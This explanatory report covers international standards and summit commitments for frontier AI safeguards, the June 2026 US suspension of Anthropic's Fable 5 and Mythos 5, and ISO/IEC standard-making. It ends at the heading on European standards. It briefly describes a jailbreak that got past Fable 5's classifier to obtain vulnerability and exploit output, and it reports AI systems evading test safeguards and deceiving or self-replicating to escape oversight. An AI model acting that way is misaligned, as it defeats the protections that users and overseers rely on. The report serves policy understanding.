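# Government standards for AI safeguards and their recognition across nations

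## Frontier models, safeguards and why one country's rules are not enough

Government standards for AI safeguards are the documents and tests that governments use, or hope to use, to judge whether an advanced AI model is safe enough to release. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models, and people in nearly every country use them over the internet. Since 2023, governments have been trying to agree on common requirements for these models. They have also had to consider whether a government that has not tested a model can rely on the assessment of one that has.

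### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines the term similarly but also includes models still under development. Claude Mythos 5, which the San Francisco company Anthropic released in June 2026, was a frontier model under both definitions. A model loses this status as newer models overtake it, so a rule written for one particular model soon becomes outdated.

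A *safeguard* is a technical or organisational measure that keeps a model from causing or enabling serious harm. Anthropic released the model behind Mythos 5 in a second version, Claude Fable 5, with many more safeguards. One of these is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each exchange and blocks requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards. It can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a class of them.

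An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Britain's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them before releasing the model in 2025. An *AI safety institute*, such as Britain's, is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce.

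A *standard* is a published document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets requirements or methods for common use. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. *Conformity assessment* means checking, by test, inspection or audit, whether something meets a standard or a legal requirement. For example, an auditor may compare a company's procedures with ISO/IEC 42001 and then issue a certificate.

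CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 and, Anthropic reports, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This evaluation was not a conformity assessment, because no agreed document specified how strong the safeguards of such a model had to be.

### One model in many countries

Fable 5 shows how a model's development, testing and use can be spread across countries. Anthropic, an American company, built the model. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute and several private organisations joined Anthropic's own staff in attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before its release on 9 June, for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic then opened the model to the public worldwide.

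Hardly anyone outside the company sees the model itself, which consists of its design and its *weights*, the numerical values it acquires in training. A customer abroad only sends prompts over the internet and gets back answers, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes. Foreign testers get more access than that, but only if the company agrees. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute access beforehand, though similar American organisations had it, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Only a week earlier, the same institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

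The power to order changes is just as unequal. Anthropic can retrain the model or tighten a classifier. The US government can use all its legal powers to press Anthropic to make changes. Any other government can set conditions for sale on its own territory, and the company can meet them or leave that market.

But a model can cause harm in any country. Someone who jailbreaks it in one country can attack a hospital network in another, whose government neither tested nor approved the model. Losing access to a model can also cause harm, as users abroad found three days after Fable 5 came out.

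### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, in April but kept it from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reported that the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get it for safety testing. By early June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic intended Mythos 5 for this group and Fable 5 for everyone else.

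Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, according to media reports compiled in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

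The order came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The government did not publish it, but reporters obtained copies. Lutnick did not, in so many words, tell Anthropic to switch anything off. He required a licence before the company exported or transferred either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", in the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's home country. The restriction therefore covered people inside the United States as well, including some of Anthropic's own employees. (The legal term "foreign person" leaves out lawful US residents, so it is a little narrower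 than the "foreign nationals" of most press reports.)

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It disabled both models for every customer, Americans included.

Anthropic's other models stayed available during the shutdown. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* reports that Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The order did not explicitly mention that version, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Anthropic had just invited the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join Glasswing, but on the day of the order ENISA learned that it would not get in.

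Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no facts to support this. His legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules cover the transfer of technology, but a customer who types prompts into a website never receives the model's weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. At least one company sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department had used private letters of this type before, mostly against particular buyers of semiconductors, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), the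 head of the export-control bureau later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of named organisations but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organisation on it was American. On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed whom to admit. ENISA began testing the model only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK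 pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The public record does not settle whether the order was justified, because almost all the technical evidence comes from Anthropic. The company found that several weaker models could spot the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing that other models didn't already offer. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests than before. The government has not published a test that would confirm or contradict Anthropic's findings, and a foreign government could not tell from the letter whether to be concerned about the model or the order.

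Anthropic itself pointed out that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so governments have no agreed point at which to act. It has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, using four measures: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. The scale is a proposal by companies and will not be a standard, in the sense used here, until a recognised body agrees to it.

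### What other governments concluded

Most of them concluded that they should not depend on a single supplier. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) quotes Carney as saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option." He did not accuse Washington of wrongdoing, but argued that it would be a mistake to carry on without diversifying. President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed the American admission that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026). A European Commission spokesperson insisted that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

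Meanwhile, Brussels had to negotiate for access with the White House rather than with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commission's action plan followed on 7 July, with nine measures on model evaluation, access and software vulnerabilities but no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Bertuzzi (2026) judged in Euronews that the plan offered little beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access.

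European researchers disagreed about the remedy. In statements that The Decoder collected, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable and should secure access through contracts, data-centre investment and credible trade threats.

Under either remedy, governments would still have to judge whether a model's safeguards were good enough. A country with guaranteed access to Fable 5 would need to know this, and so would a country that wanted to sell its own model abroad. Chatham House makes a related complaint, that cutting off foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence every government will need in a shared crisis. A common standard would not have stopped Lutnick, because his power came from American export law and a standard gives other governments no veto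 over that. But it could have given them and Anthropic definite criteria for judging his decision.

### Who can do what

| Body | Example | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards organisations | ISO and IEC | Publish common requirements and test methods | Oblige anyone to follow them |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute | Test models and publish findings | Make a company or another government act on them |
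| Summits and groupings | G7 | Agree on aims and give officials tasks | Bind a company by declaration |
| Legislators | US Congress | Turn a standard into a legal duty at home | Make law for another country |
| Government departments | US Department of Commerce | Restrict a product under existing law | Go beyond the powers the law gives them |
| Companies | Anthropic | Change the model and choose many of its testers | Overrule a lawful order |

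These divisions are less clear in practice. CAISI tests models from inside the same department that issued the June order. Legislators can also demand explanations, as members of Congress did in the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, which asked for the legal authority and factual basis for Lutnick's decision. Some groups of countries already coordinate export controls, but they decide by consensus and revise their lists too slowly to keep up with AI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

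### Promises, shared standards and accepted results

Governments that say they are working together on AI safety may be doing any of three things.

Governments may be *promising to cooperate*, as the G7 leaders did when they met at Evian in France days after the shutdown. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) records that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models and agreed on "common standards in assessments methodologies". Such a promise can start useful work, but it leaves the method undecided and does not require any laboratory to change its practices immediately.

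They may be *using the same standard*. If CAISI and the British institute both adopted a finished version of the jailbreak scale, they could score the Amazon technique on the same four measures and see where any scores differed. But each would still run its own test, and each government would still make its own decision.

A government may also *accept a foreign result*, which means counting an assessment made abroad under its own rules without repeating it. When two countries accept each other's conformity assessments, this is called mutual recognition. A shared standard makes that easier, but two countries that share one may still insist on repeating tests because neither trusts the other's laboratories. A country can also accept a result reached under different rules if it decides that those rules protect people equally well. Acceptance of this kind played no part in the events of June.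 The British institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but, as CEPA notes, it has no power to impose decisions on governments or companies.

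## What governments have promised one another, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have signed many joint texts on advanced AI, most of them at summits. In every one they promise to cooperate, and several name common standards as a goal, but none requires a government to accept another country's test result.

### Promises, standards and treaties

A *political commitment* is a public promise that its signatories do not intend to be legally binding. Leaders, ministers or companies can make one, and they usually commit to an aim, in phrases such as "we affirm" or "we plan to". A signatory that then does nothing can expect criticism but no penalty.

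Standards have no signatories, but where a law or contract makes a standard binding, an organisation that fails to meet it may lose a certificate, a customer or the right to sell.

A *treaty* is binding under international law on the states that have ratified it. If one state breaks it, the others may be entitled to suspend their own obligations or go to court, depending on the treaty. One example is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024. The summit texts are all political commitments, so their verbs matter a good deal.

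### Bletchley, November 2023

The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park in England. On its first day, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, joined the EU in signing a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading companies accepted that both had a part in testing models before and after release, above all for dangers to national security and public safety, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). The governments also shared an "ambition" to build their own testing capacity, pass results to other countries "where relevant", and work towards common standards "in due course".

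China was not a party to the statement, which gave no government a right to see any model and set no date for the standards. Formally, it was only the session chair's record of the outcome, as the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) later made clear. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said at the time that voluntary commitments would not mean much without more accountability.

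The countries at Bletchley backed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier models.

### Seoul, May 2024

At the next summit, the promises became specific enough for outsiders to check. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day, including Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a *safety framework* explaining how it would measure severe risks and what it would do about them. The deadline was the following summit, in France in February 2025.

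*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as kept in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has eight paragraphs. The most demanding commitment concerns thresholds. A company had to state at what point a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable", explain how it had chosen that point and give examples of situations that would reach it. If it could not keep a model's risks below the threshold, it was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

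But each company would set this limit for itself, taking advice from its home government only "as appropriate". It could also change its approach later, as long as it published its reasons. Two companies could therefore set very different limits and both keep the promise.

Governments meant to deal with that problem themselves. On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They named two kinds of AI capability that could pose severe risks: helping non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or self-replicating without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing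 proposals" before the French summit. They also planned to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and collaborate on testing guidelines.

The British hosts said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had only planned to collaborate and hoped to have proposals, and none had undertaken to adopt the result. China took part in the discussions in Seoul but did not sign.

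Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that ten countries and the EU also signed two texts on the summit's first day. In one, the Seoul Declaration, they supported the creation of AI safety institutes and promised to encourage networks between them, according to the copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the other, the Statement of Intent, they promised to make the institutes' technical work compatible.

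### The G7's code of conduct and the OECD questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had started its own work a year earlier. At Hiroshima in May 2023, its leaders called for common work on AI standards that would respect each member's laws and methods, IAPP reported. This became the Hiroshima AI Process. CAIDP's *G7 and Artificial Intelligence* dates the leaders' statement to 30 October 2023, the day the G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's eleven actions include finding and reducing risks before and after release and, where appropriate, adopting international technical standards.

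Any developer can claim to follow the code, so the G7 turned to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, for a way to see which ones do. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a questionnaire covering seven areas, such as how a developer identifies risks, tests its models and handles incidents. The OECD publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round that year.

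The questionnaire's common format is somewhat useful because readers can look up Google's and OpenAI's answers to the same question. But the companies describe their own practices, and the process does not include testing any models. If both companies report that outside experts attacked a model's safeguards, a reader still does not know whether the attacks were equally hard. A government could not use the answers to decide which of two models was safer.

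### Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

France held its AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, when both Seoul deadlines fell due. About sixty countries, including China and India, endorsed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits and addressed energy, jobs and access to the technology, but set no thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

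The New Delhi summit a year later drew far more signatures. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations, and the total later passed 90, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration, Fortune (2026) reported. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) opens with a Sanskrit motto about the welfare and happiness of all, reflecting its emphasis on sharing AI's benefits. The signatories agreed on voluntary principles under seven headings but made no concrete commitments, Daily Sabah noted.

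The United States and China had also both signed the Bletchley declaration, which was general too. Smaller groups without China produced the more exact texts on testing. This may be a coincidence, since the hosts had different interests, but it suggests that a summit of ninety participants would struggle to agree on one detailed standard.

### Evian, June 2026

Bitter reports that G7 leaders at the Evian summit promised "common standards in assessments methodologies", which would be their most direct promise on testing so far. But he does not name its source, and the phrase does not appear in the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more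 information and identify best practices. They did not mention thresholds or model testing. The "trusted partners" scheme was still under discussion when the leaders left the summit, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

Who attended may have mattered more than the text. Twelve chief executives joined a 110-minute working lunch on AI, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). Eight of their companies signed the Paris Declaration in November, but Google DeepMind and Meta, which were also represented at the lunch, did not.

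### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026

On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, a group led by Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems got around the safeguards on their tests and broke into real systems. They asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for qualified outsiders to assess the risks. They asked governments to "further develop and coordinate common standards", share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to evaluations they can trust. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that would, among other things, bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

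An AFP report in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), described this as a plea for binding safety measures. The plea is not itself binding, since only a legislature can make a test mandatory. The countries whose companies build the strongest models had not signed it.

The Call was open to further leaders from the start. On 21 September, the Finnish president's office listed 20 countries and the European Commission. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, there were 21 countries when the Dutch government published the text a day later, and the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing. Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France had its own declaration seven weeks later.

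### The Paris Declaration, November 2026

President Macron assembled about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, in Paris and by video. The meeting produced a statement that the Élysée titles *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government titles *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. A tenth, Sakana AI of Japan, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, with no explanation. Canada also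 names four research and civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero.

Few of the governments that backed the Call signed again in Paris. The table sorts the Call's first 20 countries and the nine on the Dutch list.

| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Only the Call | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission |
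| Only the Paris Declaration | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Neither | Among others, the United States, China and India |

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions, but that the US government, Google and Meta did not sign the call.

The Declaration goes further on testing and standards than any earlier leaders' text. Its signatories are "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. Common technical standards and test methods would support the framework. The signatories also see a role in making results easier to compare for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation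 and Science (the Network), through which government institutes work together.

The signatories also agreed to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository for them. The repository "could" hold test results, risk assessments and the procedures that testers use to attack a model. If it does, a government that has never tested a model will be able to compare two institutes' findings on it. The restriction to "non-sensitive" findings is the obvious weak point, because another laboratory would need details of how testers broke a safeguard to check the finding, and attackers would want the same details. The signatories did not decide who will design the format, who will run the repository or when either will be ready.

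The signatories also promise "strict compliance" by companies with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with supervision by those authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. The word "recognized" lets a national authority adopt a standard written by an international body or another government, and two authorities that recognised the same document would be using the same standard. But no authority has to recognise anything, and where one has neither written nor recognised a standard, companies have nothing to comply with. The phrase covers only standards, not the results of foreign tests.

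Developers commit without qualification to mechanisms that can shut down a model under their control, even during training. But they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic could probably leave the British institute out of its pre-release testing again, as it did with Mythos 5.1, without breaking this promise.

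Governments accepted one clear duty, to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. They agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with serious incidents.

The published versions differ slightly. The French and Dutch copies list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian copy leaves it out. The word may only be left over from an earlier draft, but its omission is unfortunate because a government that wants to rely on a foreign assessment needs some way to verify it.

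Britain wants to bring international AI norms to the G20, a group of large economies, when it holds the group's presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

British hosts have also collected promises from companies alone. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, after King Charles III invited them to talks in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the text. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that the companies pledge to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control, but found it unclear whether the principles are binding. Google signed these general principles after staying out of a November declaration that would have committed it to standards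 and outside evaluation.

### What became of the Seoul promises

The Seoul texts are the best test of all this because they had a deadline, and it passed long ago.

The governments had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit of February 2025, but they missed that date. Neither the statement from that summit nor the New Delhi declaration contains any thresholds. In September 2026 the signatories of the Call mentioned thresholds only as something a future institution might watch over, and the Paris Declaration does not use the word. In November 2026 Stanciuc reported that there were still no shared risk limits. Two and a half years after Seoul, governments have jointly settled only the ministers' two examples of severe capabilities, and they never said how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

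The companies did better. Four more joined the original sixteen, and the UK government had added their names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), by 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tracks which companies have published safety policies. The table follows its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as it stood in December 2025.

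| Safety framework | Original sixteen | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Not published | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

So ten of the original sixteen companies had kept the promise, and twelve of all twenty. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had already counted twelve in March, so every company that published a policy did so within weeks of the deadline or earlier. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one by December, and neither had Mistral AI, which signed the Paris Declaration eleven months later.

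Counting documents is also a lenient test. In February 2025, the Midas Project (2025), which checks whether AI companies keep their promises, compared each company's framework with the full wording of the commitments. It found that most of the sixteen companies had missed at least one part, including Meta and xAI, which are both in the top row of the table. METR also warns that listing a framework does not mean endorsing it.

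The Seoul commitments also allow companies to change their frameworks after publication. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them since February 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Some of the changes may well be improvements, since models and tests have changed so much in that time. But a foreign government that used the framework to judge Anthropic's safeguards in January 2026 would have had to reread it in February and several more times that year.

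### Whether such texts are empty

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Declaration lacks teeth. The same could be said of every text since Bletchley. No signatory has faced a penalty for breaking one, and the wording is often so loose that it is hard to say what would count as a breach. The promise of shared standards has hardly advanced in three years. In 2023 the standards were to come "in due course", and in 2026 they "would" support a framework that does not exist yet. These promises also did not stop the United States, which had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, from restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

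Defenders of the texts saw the signatures as a first step. When the companies signed the commitments in Seoul, Bengio welcomed them and said regulation would have to follow. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for national laws. On this view, a declaration is useful if it gives later negotiators a common vocabulary and officials permission to start work.

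There is decent evidence for that. Bengio's group had an interim report ready by the time ministers met in Seoul. The Network followed the Statement of Intent within six months, with nearly the same members, and the Paris signatories now rely on it for comparable results. The vocabulary has also lasted. Before Seoul, only a few companies had a safety framework with thresholds, and California has since required the largest developers to publish one. This doesn't prove that the declarations caused these changes, since Britain and the United States were setting up institutes anyway and Anthropic had published its first framework before Bletchley. But the Seoul commitments set a deadline for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and all three had published frameworks by March 2025.

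Companies and named groups mostly kept the promises they could carry out alone by writing a report or publishing a framework, so the criticism that the promises were empty is too broad. Governments did not fulfil the promise that required them to agree with one another on a limit. Most of what is new in the Paris Declaration is similarly difficult, because a common framework and a standard format both require agreement on substance, and this time the signatories set no deadline.

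## Technical standards from international and European standards bodies

The governments and companies that signed the declarations of 2023 to 2026 repeatedly promised common technical standards, but it is standards organisations that write them. Most of these are private bodies in which engineers, companies and officials agree on a text. For AI, the most active is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write AI standards at the European Commission's request, and ETSI covers telecommunications and digital services. These bodies have finished documents on how a company should manage AI and how to protect an AI system from attackers, but none specifies how strong a frontier model's safeguards must be.

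### How ISO and IEC make a standard

Each country has one vote, which its national standards body casts (ANSI for the United States, BSI for Britain, SAC for China). AI companies and government safety institutes have no vote, so they can only persuade their national body or supply it with experts. SC 42 had 39 participating members and 26 observers in August 2024, according to Kristina Fort's policy paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

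If BSI wanted to turn the jailbreak scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies into an international standard, it would submit a proposal under the joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026). SC 42's participating members would normally have 12 weeks to vote on it. The proposal would need two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting any "no" vote without a stated reason. In a committee of this size, at least five of the countries in favour would also have to promise to provide experts.

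The experts form a working group and write the draft. They act in a personal capacity and do not formally represent their countries. Once they agree on a text, the committee's members usually get eight weeks to comment, and the committee has to respond to every comment. This process may repeat several times before the committee's chair decides that the members have reached consensus.

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The chair must hear objectors and try in good faith to satisfy them, but can go ahead if that fails. A country that disliked the jailbreak scale could therefore delay it at this stage but not veto it.

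Two rounds of national voting follow, open to all national bodies, including those outside SC 42. Voting lasts 12 weeks on the enquiry draft and six on the final draft. The committee can skip the final vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes. In each round, at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. The second condition can be stricter. If all 39 participating members voted and nobody else did, ten votes against, with reasons given, would defeat a draft that 29 countries supported.

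The votes and one round of comments take 38 weeks at their default lengths, not counting drafting. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that doesn't reach the final vote within 36 months, unless the committee has obtained the one extension it is allowed, of up to a year. An optional preliminary stage of up to two years can come before the 36 months begin.

Developers release frontier models much faster than standards bodies complete standards. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026. If SC 42 had registered a project on the day the first version was announced, that project could still be waiting for its final vote in April 2029.

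ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, took about as long to develop as the rules allow. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the subject in October 2019 and approved the project plan a year later, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The project started two years before ChatGPT's release, and the standard was published in 2023.

Two other routes are quicker. A *technical specification* suits a subject that is still developing, and it can go to an eight-week committee vote without the wider enquiry. A *publicly available specification* is for urgent needs. The chair can put an outside organisation's existing document to an eight-week vote, which passes with a simple majority of the participating members who vote. If the companies finished their jailbreak scale, it could become an ISO/IEC publicly available specification within months. But the directives allow competing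 specifications on the same subject, so this route could also produce two rival scales.

Speed remains a problem after publication. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, standards bodies generally review a standard at least once every five years, although a committee can start earlier. A document about how to run a company may well stay current for five years, but a list of attacks to try on a model probably won't.

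### Managing, testing and setting a level

How much the delay matters therefore depends on what a standard contains. A *management-system standard* specifies which procedures an organisation should have. A *test-method standard* specifies how to measure something, so that different laboratories measure it the same way. A *performance standard* sets a level that the product must reach.

Three kinds of standard could apply to the classifier that guards Fable 5 against requests for help with cyberattacks. A management-system standard could require Anthropic to assess the risk of such cyberattacks and put someone in charge of reducing it. A test-method standard could specify which attacks to try on the classifier and what counts as a success. A performance standard could require the classifier to block, say, 99% of those test attacks.

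ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. An auditor who certifies a company under it checks whether the company has an AI policy, has assessed the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and has made named staff responsible for the measures it chose. The company must also audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether practice matches the paperwork, but does not test the model by attacking it.

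The certificate lists the organisation and the activities audited, and records that the management system meets the standard. It does not cover the strength of any particular safeguard. Because it is issued to the company, not for a particular model, the company can replace a model without losing its certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on what a model may do because it has to suit every organisation that makes or uses AI, from a hospital with a scheduling tool to a frontier developer. Each organisation decides how much risk it will accept, so two developers could choose very different limits and both be certified. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness. If an auditor had visited Anthropic after Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak, the auditor could have asked whether the company had a procedure for such reports and followed it. The standard cannot be used to decide whether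 the jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing Fable 5.

A certificate cannot replace a test of the model, but it has some value to a foreign government because it means an outsider has checked the company's procedures. Companies that answer the OECD's questionnaire, by contrast, only describe their own procedures.

### The European standards

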